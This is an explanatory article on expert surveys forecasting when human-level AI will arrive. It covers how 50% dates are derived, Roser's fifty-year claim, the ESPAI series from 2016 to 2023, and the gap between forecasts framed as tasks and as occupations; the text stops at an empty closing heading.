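# Expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

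## What does "a 50% chance within fifty years" mean, and where does the figure come from?

Expert forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do all the tasks that people can do. Researchers have collected such estimates since 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The results usually reach the public as a single date or span of years. In *AI timelines* (2023), a much-quoted review of the forecasts for Our World in Data, Max Roser of the University of Oxford concluded that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within fifty years. Readers sometimes turn this into a date, 2073.

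The sentence is easy to misread because it combines a probability with a count of forecasters, and because the event it describes is slightly different from the one most of them had in mind.

### The event that people are forecasting

Roser describes human-level AI as a machine, or a network of machines, that can carry out the same range of tasks as humans, including the work of a translator, doctor, teacher or driver. A companion article, Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, explains that human ability is a familiar yardstick, but that machines don't approach it evenly. They passed people at chess long ago and hold far more in memory. A system at least as good as humans in every domain would therefore be well ahead of them in many, so Roser thinks "human-level" may turn out to be a misnomer.

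Nobody can run a survey on so loose a notion, so each research team writes its own definition. Four names come up constantly.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives them in full. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser name for human-level AI, and each forecasting project defines it in its own way. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

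For both HLMI and FAOL, the researchers told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A country could therefore reach HLMI while every lawyer still had a job, as long as machines able to do the lawyers' work existed.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what the machine can do. Definitions still vary. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, count AI as transformative once it replaces humans for at least half of economically useful work, and they note that their field has no agreed threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes three levels of transformation instead of one. Roser thinks human-level AI would certainly transform the world, but that AI might also do so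 without matching people at everything.

### From three answers to a 50% date

Surveys in this field usually ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance of existing within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 80. Drawing a smooth rising line through these three points gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each year. If T is the year it arrives, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The curve can level off but can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060.

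The 50% date is the year in which the curve crosses one half, which for this researcher is 30 years out. To the researcher, the event seems as likely to come by then as to come later or never. This doesn't mean the researcher expects it in that particular year, which may have a chance of only a percent or two on the curve.

Some respondents are instead given specific years (10, 20 and 40 years from now in the AI Impacts surveys) and asked for a probability at each. If someone answers 10%, 30% and 60%, an analyst has to infer the 50% date from a curve, and a straight line between the last two points would put it at about 33 years. The inference is less reliable when the final answer is below 50%, because the 50% date then lies beyond the last year asked about. This is common, as the median answer for the 40-year mark in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was exactly 50% (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should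 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

To draw the curves, Zhang and colleagues fit each person's three answers to a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. They wanted a whole curve because judging forecasters on isolated answers is unfair. A forecaster who thought an event likely by 7 July looks badly wrong if it comes on 14 July, although the forecast was nearly right. But every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't represent the view that human-level AI may never come. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of the 164 people who finished the questionnaire gave at least one answer that the team took to mean "never". If a person puts a 60% chance on "never", an accurate cumulative curve would level off at 40% and have no 50% date.

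A 50% date also doesn't show how certain the forecaster is about the timing. One person might see a 10% chance by 2055 and a 90% chance by 2065, while another sees a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2150, and both could have a 50% date of 2060. The second person has much more reason to prepare for an early arrival. Adamczewski therefore recommends that anyone summarising a survey give at least two points on the probability curve.

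An average of many experts' forecasts can reflect each expert's own uncertainty, disagreement between experts, or both. Suppose ten experts all give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2105, which are the averages that Roser quotes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. These experts agree with each other, but each is very unsure. Now suppose that five experts are certain it will arrive in 2035 and the other five are certain it will arrive in 2105. The average probability for 2060 is 50% in both cases.

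Real surveys contain a lot of both. As a measure of the disagreement, Adamczewski calculated from the 2023 answers that a quarter of experts gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Polling more people does not remove this disagreement. The 2023 survey had a narrower statistical margin than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues warned that this was because a larger sample gives a more exact estimate of the average opinion, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

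### What Roser put on the chart

The main chart in Roser's article covers 1,128 forecasters by his count: 812 AI experts from three surveys, 315 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and one researcher, Ajeya Cotra, then at the nonprofit Open Philanthropy.

The chart includes forecasts from 1,128 people, but they are three kinds of evidence and are not comparable. Each of the 812 experts appears individually, with a line at that person's 50% date. The 315 Metaculus users appear as one pooled estimate. Cotra's forecast comes from a long study of trends in computing power rather than a survey. Roser shows the three kinds side by side and does not calculate a single date from them.

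Of the 812 experts on the chart, 356 answered a survey that AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and that 738 (17%) replied. Roser counts 356 complete answers to the question on human-level AI. The other 456 experts answered one of two older surveys. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs mainly in the autumn of 2019, also among NeurIPS and ICML authors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Some participants in 2022 had already taken the 2019 survey or an earlier one in the AI Impacts series, so the total may include a few people twice.

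Roser's colleague Charlie Giattino, who also co-authored the 2019 survey, calculated the individual timelines from the three sets of data. Every respondent to the 2018 survey had stated a 50% date, so he had little to calculate there. In the two later surveys, only some respondents had done so. The others had given probabilities for fixed years, and their 50% dates are inferred in the way described above.

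The three groups were also not forecasting quite the same thing:

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do | At or above the level of a typical human |

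For the last row, Roser's team had to choose among five scenarios from the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The scenarios varied in what share of human tasks AI could do, and whether it was many separate systems or a single broadly capable one. The team picked the scenario in which AI systems collectively handle 99% of tasks, judging it the closest match to the other surveys. That seems right, but the choice affects the date. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 50 years away for 99% of tasks and 25 years away for 90%, which is the threshold in the 2019 survey.

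The 2022 survey told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who feared a world war in the 2040s was supposed to leave that risk out of the forecast. Without this assumption, the same people would presumably have given somewhat later dates.

### Three claims of different strength

Roser draws several conclusions from the chart, and people who quote the article tend to run them together.

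The most exact figure comes from the 356 respondents of 2022. Each gave a year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Half of the respondents gave a year before 2061, and 90% gave one within the next hundred years.

AI Impacts got a different date, 2059, from the same survey by averaging all the individual curves and finding the year in which the average crossed 50%. The two procedures happen to give similar dates here. Grace and colleagues later restated the 2059 date as 2060, after small changes to the code and the data cleaning. Roser's appendix also gives 2061 as the combined date from the earlier survey of 2016, which is a separate result.

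In all three surveys, more than half of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by some point in the 2060s.

The fifty-year sentence is even looser. Roser writes that the majority of those who study the question believe there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within the next fifty years. One difference is the group it describes. Most of the people on the chart are machine learning researchers who had published at, or attended, a conference. They know the technology, but few of them study when human-level AI will arrive, so "those who study this question" fits Cotra and regular Metaculus forecasters better.

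The sentence also changes the event being forecast. The surveys asked about machines that match or beat people at all or nearly all tasks, but the sentence is about transformative AI, which only Cotra was forecasting by that name. The change is defensible if human-level AI would transform the world, as Roser holds. Anybody who gives human-level AI an even chance by 2060 should then give transformative AI at least an even chance by about the same time, and perhaps earlier, since less capable AI might be enough. The dates may not match exactly because a machine can be feasible for years before it changes an economy, and the surveys asked respondents to consider only feasibility. How much this matters depends on how fast one expects firms and governments to adopt such machines, which none of the three definitions covers.

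Fifty years looks like a round figure long enough to hold for every group on the chart. The 2018 survey has the latest median, 2068, which is 50 years after the survey. For the 2022 survey alone, about forty years would have been enough, since its median is 2061, 39 years after the survey. Using fifty years makes the statement safe, but also uninformative about when the typical expert expects human-level AI.

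### A majority of forecasters is not a combined probability

Even if most forecasters have a 50% date before 2073, forecasters taken together may not give the event a 50% chance by 2073. The table illustrates this with two invented panels of three people. It gives the probability that each member puts on human-level AI by 2073.

| | A | B | C | Average probability | Members with a 50% date by 2073 |
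|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 55% | 60% | 5% | 40% | 2 of 3 |
| Panel 2 | 95% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 1 of 3 |

On Panel 1, most members put the chance of human-level AI by 2073 above 50%, but C's doubt pulls the average down to 40%, so the average passes 50% only after that date. On Panel 2, most members don't reach 50% until after 2073, but A's confidence lifts the average above 50% before then. So the majority claim can be true when the combined claim is false, and vice versa.

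The two claims can differ because a head count records only whether each person is above or below 50%, so 51% and 99% count the same. An average also reflects how far each person is from 50%, so one very confident or very doubtful person can move the result. The two claims do coincide if forecasts are combined by taking the middle probability instead of the average. The middle value is 55% on Panel 1 and 45% on Panel 2, in line with the majority each time. But AI Impacts has always used the average for its headline dates, so a reader cannot assume that a "combined" forecast follows the majority.

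The gap between the median and the mean can be large in real data, particularly when someone averages years instead of probabilities. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Their report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a median 50% date of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for all respondents together. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a handful of very distant dates will raise a mean without changing the median. Either year could fairly be reported as the date experts expect.

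### Where 2073 comes from

The year 2073 comes from adding fifty to 2023, the year on Roser's article, and isn't in his argument. Roser gives November 2022 as the time of writing, and fifty years from then is 2072. The answers behind the fifty-year figure date from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, and each respondent was counting from a different day.

A bigger problem is that the sum turns a limit into an estimate. If most houses on a street sold for less than £500,000, nobody would report £500,000 as the typical price. Similarly, "most forecasters have a 50% date within fifty years" means that the typical date falls somewhere in that period, and the last year is the least likely place for it.

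Every central date in the article is earlier than 2073. The median of the 2022 survey is just before 2061, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives 2060. The Metaculus forecast was 2040 in November 2022. Cotra's 2020 study put the 50% chance at 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to 2040. Saying that experts expect human-level AI in 2073 therefore puts it more than a decade later than the best-known survey on the chart does, and more than three decades later than the forecasts Roser took from outside the surveys.

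Adamczewski later calculated a 50% date of 2073 from the 2023 survey by pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and taking medians. The match with Roser's sentence, which is older than the data, is a coincidence.

The chart also shows opinion as it stood at the end of 2022. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all the groups of forecasters it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years.

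### Roser's own cautions

Roser's article already contains much of the likely criticism of the fifty-year figure. Roser warns that experts in a technology are not necessarily experts in predicting it, and cites the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who have studied experts' poor record of forecasting in their own fields. Roser's example is Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. A footnote adds the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed harnessing nuclear energy as "moonshine". Both experts were too pessimistic, but Roser does not argue that AI researchers must be making the same mistake, and says that forecasts could be wrong in either direction.

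Roser concedes that the 17% who replied in 2022 may differ from the people who did not. Researchers who ran similar surveys compared respondents with non-respondents on traits such as gender, citations and place of education, and found only small differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot rule out that people with strong views about human-level AI are more likely to respond, because nobody knows the views of those who did not.

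The caution about wording applies most strongly to the fifty-year claim itself, because people give very different answers to logically equivalent questions. Roser's appendix gives an example from the 2016 survey. Respondents asked about machines doing every task gave 2061, on average, as the year when the chance would reach 50%. A smaller group, asked about machines doing every occupation, gave 2138. The chart shows only the answers about tasks. If Roser had used the occupation answers instead, it would have been hard to find a majority whose 50% date fell within fifty years. The Our World in Data article discloses the 77-year gap, but in the notes at the end, far below the takeaway that people quote.

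Roser also stresses that definitions differ greatly between studies. The system Cotra had in mind would change the world far more than the one Metaculus users were forecasting. In a footnote, Roser regrets that the field tends to report only 50% dates. Roser would also like to see higher thresholds, such as the year by which experts are 80% confident that the technology will have arrived. That date would be more useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on its arrival.

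Roser draws a fairly modest conclusion from the surveys, that most AI experts take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports any particular year, since even a researcher who doesn't see a 50% chance until 2138 takes the prospect seriously.

People who repeated the claim have not always included its cautions. On 7 February 2023, the date given on the article, Aldred (2023), in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines*, shared it on a forum of the effective altruism movement and quoted the two main takeaways in full. The post included Roser's statement that there is no consensus and the fifty-year sentence, but not the appendix on wording and definitions. The World Economic Forum republished the text that month as Roser's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), with a summary at the top stating that 90% of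 those working in the field "believe it's plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within a hundred years. Roser's 90% were people who put the chance of human-level AI within that time at 50% or more. Someone who put it at 10% might well call the idea plausible but would not be counted in that 90%.

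## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Roser's chart draws on surveys from 2018, 2019 and 2022. By then researchers had been polling each other about human-level AI for fifty years, and in 2023 AI Impacts ran a survey much larger than any on the chart. The table lists the main surveys, with the years by which each group gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Survey | Who answered | Answers | What machines must be able to do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
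|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Show intelligence at adult human level | – | about 2022 | – |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | People at a conference on AGI | 21 | Nobel-level research | – | 2045 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, including the most-cited AI authors | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
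| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 259 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 164 | 99% of the tasks people do for pay, at or above the level of a typical human | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences as in 2016 | 289 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2035 | 2060 | 2105 |
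| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 461 | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | – |

ESPAI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that AI Impacts runs. A dash means that the survey did not ask for that probability or that the published summary omits the date. The 2018 dates come from adding the respondents' median number of years to 2018. The 10% and 90% dates for 2019 are those Roser quotes.

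The 50% dates range from 2022 to 2068 and show no steady trend. Much of the variation comes from differences in who answered and what they had to forecast. Only the three ESPAI surveys used the same question with similar respondents, so they are the best evidence of how opinion has changed.

### Polls before 2016

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. Nobody chose 5 years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reproduces the other figures from Michie's graph as 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50 years. These add up to only 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people than percentages. Either way, the median answer is 50 years, which gives 2022. That is only roughly a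 50% date, because Michie asked for a single estimate and not a probability. Roser also arrived at a figure of 50 years when he wrote in 2022.

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, polled their audience. It included all the surviving participants of the workshop. One question was when, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The organisers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published them.

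Three years later Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got nearly the opposite answer from 21 people at a conference on AGI. The group gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Their 50% date was 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The difference may reflect who was asked, since these people had chosen to attend a conference about building human-level AI and presumably few of them thought it impossible. It is hard to think of anything that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009 that would explain it.

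Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at another specialist conference in 2011. They asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the median answer for 50% was 2050. Several later surveys have used the same three probabilities.

Müller and Bostrom then sought a larger and more varied sample. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people and received 170 answers. They approached the hundred most-cited authors in AI, people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, and members of the Greek AI association. The AGI conference group gave 72 of the 170 answers, and its earlier forecasts lowered the overall median. That group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups.

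Müller and Bostrom coined the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid the associations of terms such as "artificial general intelligence". They defined it as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They conceded that they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. AI Impacts later used the same name with a much stricter definition, so HLMI means different things in the 2012 and 2016 surveys.

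Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 did so, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the median. The 2075 in the table is therefore somewhat too early as a summary of the whole group. The 2040 figure is less affected, since only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date.

### How the targets differ

The surveys since 2012 differ both in how much machines must be able to do and in how well they must do it.

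ESPAI's definition is the strictest, because it requires machines to do every task. If machines could do everything except some delicate manual repair work, they would not yet count as HLMI. They would still easily meet the 99% threshold that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used and the 90% threshold in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

The standards of performance are harder to rank, partly because "typical human" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would let a machine match humans at surgery by doing no better than someone without medical training. Most respondents probably took it to mean a typical person in that line of work. Zhang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by comparing machines with the median person who is paid to do the task. ESPAI also considers cost, so a machine that did a job very well but cost ten times a worker's wage would not count.

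The best evidence of how much forecasts depend on the share of work AI must be able to do comes from the 2018 survey, because the same people gave dates for several thresholds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about tasks, not whole jobs, so an AI system that can do half of a lawyer's tasks counts even if it can't replace the lawyer. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI doing half of all tasks was 10 years away. They expected the step from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as it would take to reach 90% from the 2018 level.

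Surveys with easier targets do not always produce much earlier dates. The 2019 respondents gave 2060 for more than 90% of tasks, while the 2016 respondents gave 2061 for every task. The 2018 respondents gave 2043 for 90% of tasks, 17 years earlier than the 2019 respondents gave for a similar target.

Part of the difference between 2018 and 2019 may come from the samples. More than a quarter of the complete answers in 2018 came from attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who tended to give earlier dates. It may also be that people who see only one definition answer with a general idea of human-level AI in mind and pay little attention to the exact threshold. The 2018 respondents saw 50%, 90% and 99% in turn, which would have encouraged them to spread out their dates. None of the surveys tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the precise definitions in the table affect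 the answers less than their wording suggests.

The 10% dates are even less comparable than the 50% dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the median respondent's 10% date, which was 25 years away. AI Impacts uses an average, so a minority confident of early arrival can bring the group's probability to 10% early. This probably explains some of the odd contrast between the 10% dates of 2043 for 99% of tasks and 2025 for all tasks.

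### ESPAI from 2016 to 2022

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first ESPAI. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and received 352 replies between early May and late June 2016. They developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers and consulted the definitions in all the earlier surveys. They started from Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and deliberately made the target harder.

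The researchers' averaged forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. A smaller group was asked instead about full automation of labor and forecast much later dates.

Grace and colleagues pointed out that earlier surveys with less demanding targets should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates, and Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 fits this. The 21-year gap between the two surveys' dates is therefore poor evidence that experts pushed back their forecasts between 2012 and 2016, especially since the samples were also very different.

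In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, asked AI and robotics researchers almost the same question about HLMI that Grace and colleagues had asked machine learning researchers. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and colleagues compared these dates with 2057 from their own survey and concluded that their result would hold for experts outside machine learning.

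The 2019 survey made it possible to compare forecasts from the same people at two different times, which is rare in this field. Zhang and colleagues surveyed new people but also went back to everyone who had answered in 2016, and they matched 49 individuals' answers across the two surveys. These people received the original HLMI definition, not the new one with the 90% threshold. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

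The shift of 14 years in three years was not statistically significant, with only 49 people in the sample, but it is no evidence that researchers were moving to earlier dates before 2020. The larger 2019 sample had a 50% date close to that of 2016. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as stability, but the 2019 definition was easier to meet, which weakens that interpretation. If respondents took the new definition seriously, an unchanged date would mean that they had become slightly more pessimistic. AI Impacts warns against comparing most of the 2019 data directly with its own surveys for this reason.

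AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022. It contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2021. Grace and colleagues used 461 answers about HLMI, more than the 356 that Roser counted as complete. Together, the responses gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey.

The date hardly moved in six years, despite large advances such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers had presumably already expected a good deal of progress, so they had little reason to change their forecasts. The 10% date even became later, moving from 2025 to 2029.

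### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran the next survey in October 2023. This time it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five major AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It had about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the HLMI forecast uses only 1,714 answers.

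The researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a 10% chance by 2027, two years earlier. Their date for full automation of labor also moved earlier, but it remained in the next century.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved two years later. The gap between the two dates shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Respondents in 2023 were therefore no more confident than those in 2016 that HLMI would arrive by the mid-2020s, but they thought it much more likely to arrive in the 2030s and 2040s.

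The survey also included an indirect estimate of the date, which did not require respondents to think about HLMI. They named the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If a respondent thought their area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI forecast.

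Grace and colleagues regard this as a very rough check. It assumes a constant pace, but most respondents reported that progress had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. Reaching human level in a single area such as speech recognition is also far short of reaching it in every task, which would make 19 years too short. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the closeness of 19 and 24 may be partly luck. The check does show that the direct answers were not wildly inconsistent with the progress respondents perceived in their own work.

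### Did opinion really change in 2023?

A 13-year shift between two surveys about fourteen months apart is so large that something in the method may have produced it. The obvious possible explanations are changed questions, chance, and the addition of four new venues. AI Impacts published enough detail to check all three.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the survey's questions as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions only new questions and minor edits to the descriptions of individual tasks. Respondents who give probabilities for fixed years are normally asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, but an early version of the HLMI question mistakenly said 40 instead of 50, and the team kept the 40 in later surveys so that the answers would remain comparable.

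Grace and colleagues checked whether the shift could be due to chance using Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the most extreme answers at each end. This suits the data because a few people give dates thousands of years away. The average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. A little over one year of this is the time that passed between the surveys, so even at the lower end of the interval, the forecast date moved about six years earlier.

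The test covered only the half of the sample who had named a year for each probability. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and people asked that way tend to give later dates. But in 2023 even this second group's 50% date was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both halves combined in 2022.

Adding four venues to the 2023 survey made practically no difference to its forecast of 2047 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original conferences, with those who had published only at the new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving differed by about three months.

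One reason to be careful about the size of the shift is that forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, one might expect these nearer forecasts to have moved more. But in 2023 they expected most of the tasks within ten years, so these dates had less room to move than a date nearly four decades away. Researchers may also have become more confident about the last stage, from systems that do many tasks to systems that do all of them, without changing their minds much about the next few years.

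Together, the checks make it very likely that opinion among published AI researchers changed between mid-2022 and late 2023. They do not show whether the new opinion is more accurate. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals over time, so its survey cannot show whether most researchers changed their forecasts a little or some changed them a lot.

### What happened between the two surveys

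AI Impacts called the period between the surveys "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 the following March. Google launched its Bard chatbot, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Grace and colleagues list these events as background to the survey, along with two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

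The new language models are probably the main reason researchers changed their minds. However, the survey had no question about why people held their views, and the models arrived with a great deal of publicity. Someone who moved their date from 2060 to 2045 might have been impressed by GPT-4, or might have noticed that respected colleagues were now talking about human-level AI as something that could arrive soon.

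In each survey, AI Impacts also asked whether progress in the respondent's own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so it rose only slightly between the last two surveys, while the HLMI date jumped. The question covers a person's whole time in an area, typically about five years, so it would not pick up one remarkable year very well. Still, the answers fit the idea that many researchers changed their forecasts because of progress they saw elsewhere in AI, most likely in language models, rather than in their own areas.

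### The latest answers are from October 2023

AI Impacts ran its fourth ESPAI in 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that the results were "coming soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

Other researchers have since run large surveys on different subjects. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence of how researchers see current risks, not as predictions. The survey is larger than ESPAI 2023, but this open-ended question doesn't provide a date for the arrival of human-level AI.

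*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey, which made the news in November 2026, favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The reported result does not include a date for human-level AI.

ESPAI 2023 is still the latest large survey of AI researchers with published forecast dates, and its answers are more than three years old. Their age matters more now than it would have between 2016 and 2022, because the 50% date moved by only one year in that period and then by 13 years in little over a year.

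Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a more recent forecast, using ESPAI's definition of HLMI, from people who took part in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals with views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. Their typical date is 17 years earlier than the one from ESPAI 2023. Without a new survey of published researchers, we can't tell how much of that gap reflects a change of opinion since 2023 and how much reflects who chose to take part.

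## How much does the wording of the question change the date?

The surveys described so far asked different people different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their dates comes from the wording. Two experiments in the AI Impacts surveys isolate the effect of wording by giving random groups of respondents different versions of a question. Random groups are alike on average, so a large difference in their answers has to come from the question. Psychologists call it a framing effect when two versions of a question ask for the same thing in different words and get different answers.

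One experiment compares a question about tasks with a question about occupations, and in 2023 their 50% dates were 69 years apart. The other compares two ways of asking for the same probabilities, which gave dates 17 years apart.

### Tasks and occupations

Most respondents forecast HLMI, which is about tasks. A smaller group, 774 people in 2023, forecast FAOL, which is about occupations. Grace and colleagues give these 50% dates:

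| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2138 that Roser quotes for 2016 comes from the original publication on that survey, which put FAOL 122 years away.)

A gap this large in three separate surveys is not due to chance. The gap is much narrower at the 10% probability level, which the 2023 respondents placed at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

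The wording also affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly moved, the FAOL date became 28 years later.

The two questions have most of their text in common:

| Part of the question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Whether the machines must exist | Machines "can accomplish" every task | Machines "could be built" for any occupation |
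| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| Exceptions | Ignore aspects in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Feasibility or use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None |
| Questions just before it | No sequence about occupations | Dates for four named occupations, and for one that the respondent expected to be among the last |

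Read literally, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other occupation. FAOL may even be slightly easier to reach, because it is enough that people could build the machines. If HLMI implies FAOL, then for any year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The survey answers don't come close to meeting this condition. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 curves with AI Impacts' own method and found that the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051, four years after the chance of HLMI reaches 50%.

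Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, depending on how one thinks occupations relate to tasks. A job could be more than a list of tasks, since a worker also has to decide what to do next and take responsibility for the result. But deciding what to do next is also a task, and it is hard to see what else in a job would take machines another 69 years.

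### Does FAOL require deployment?

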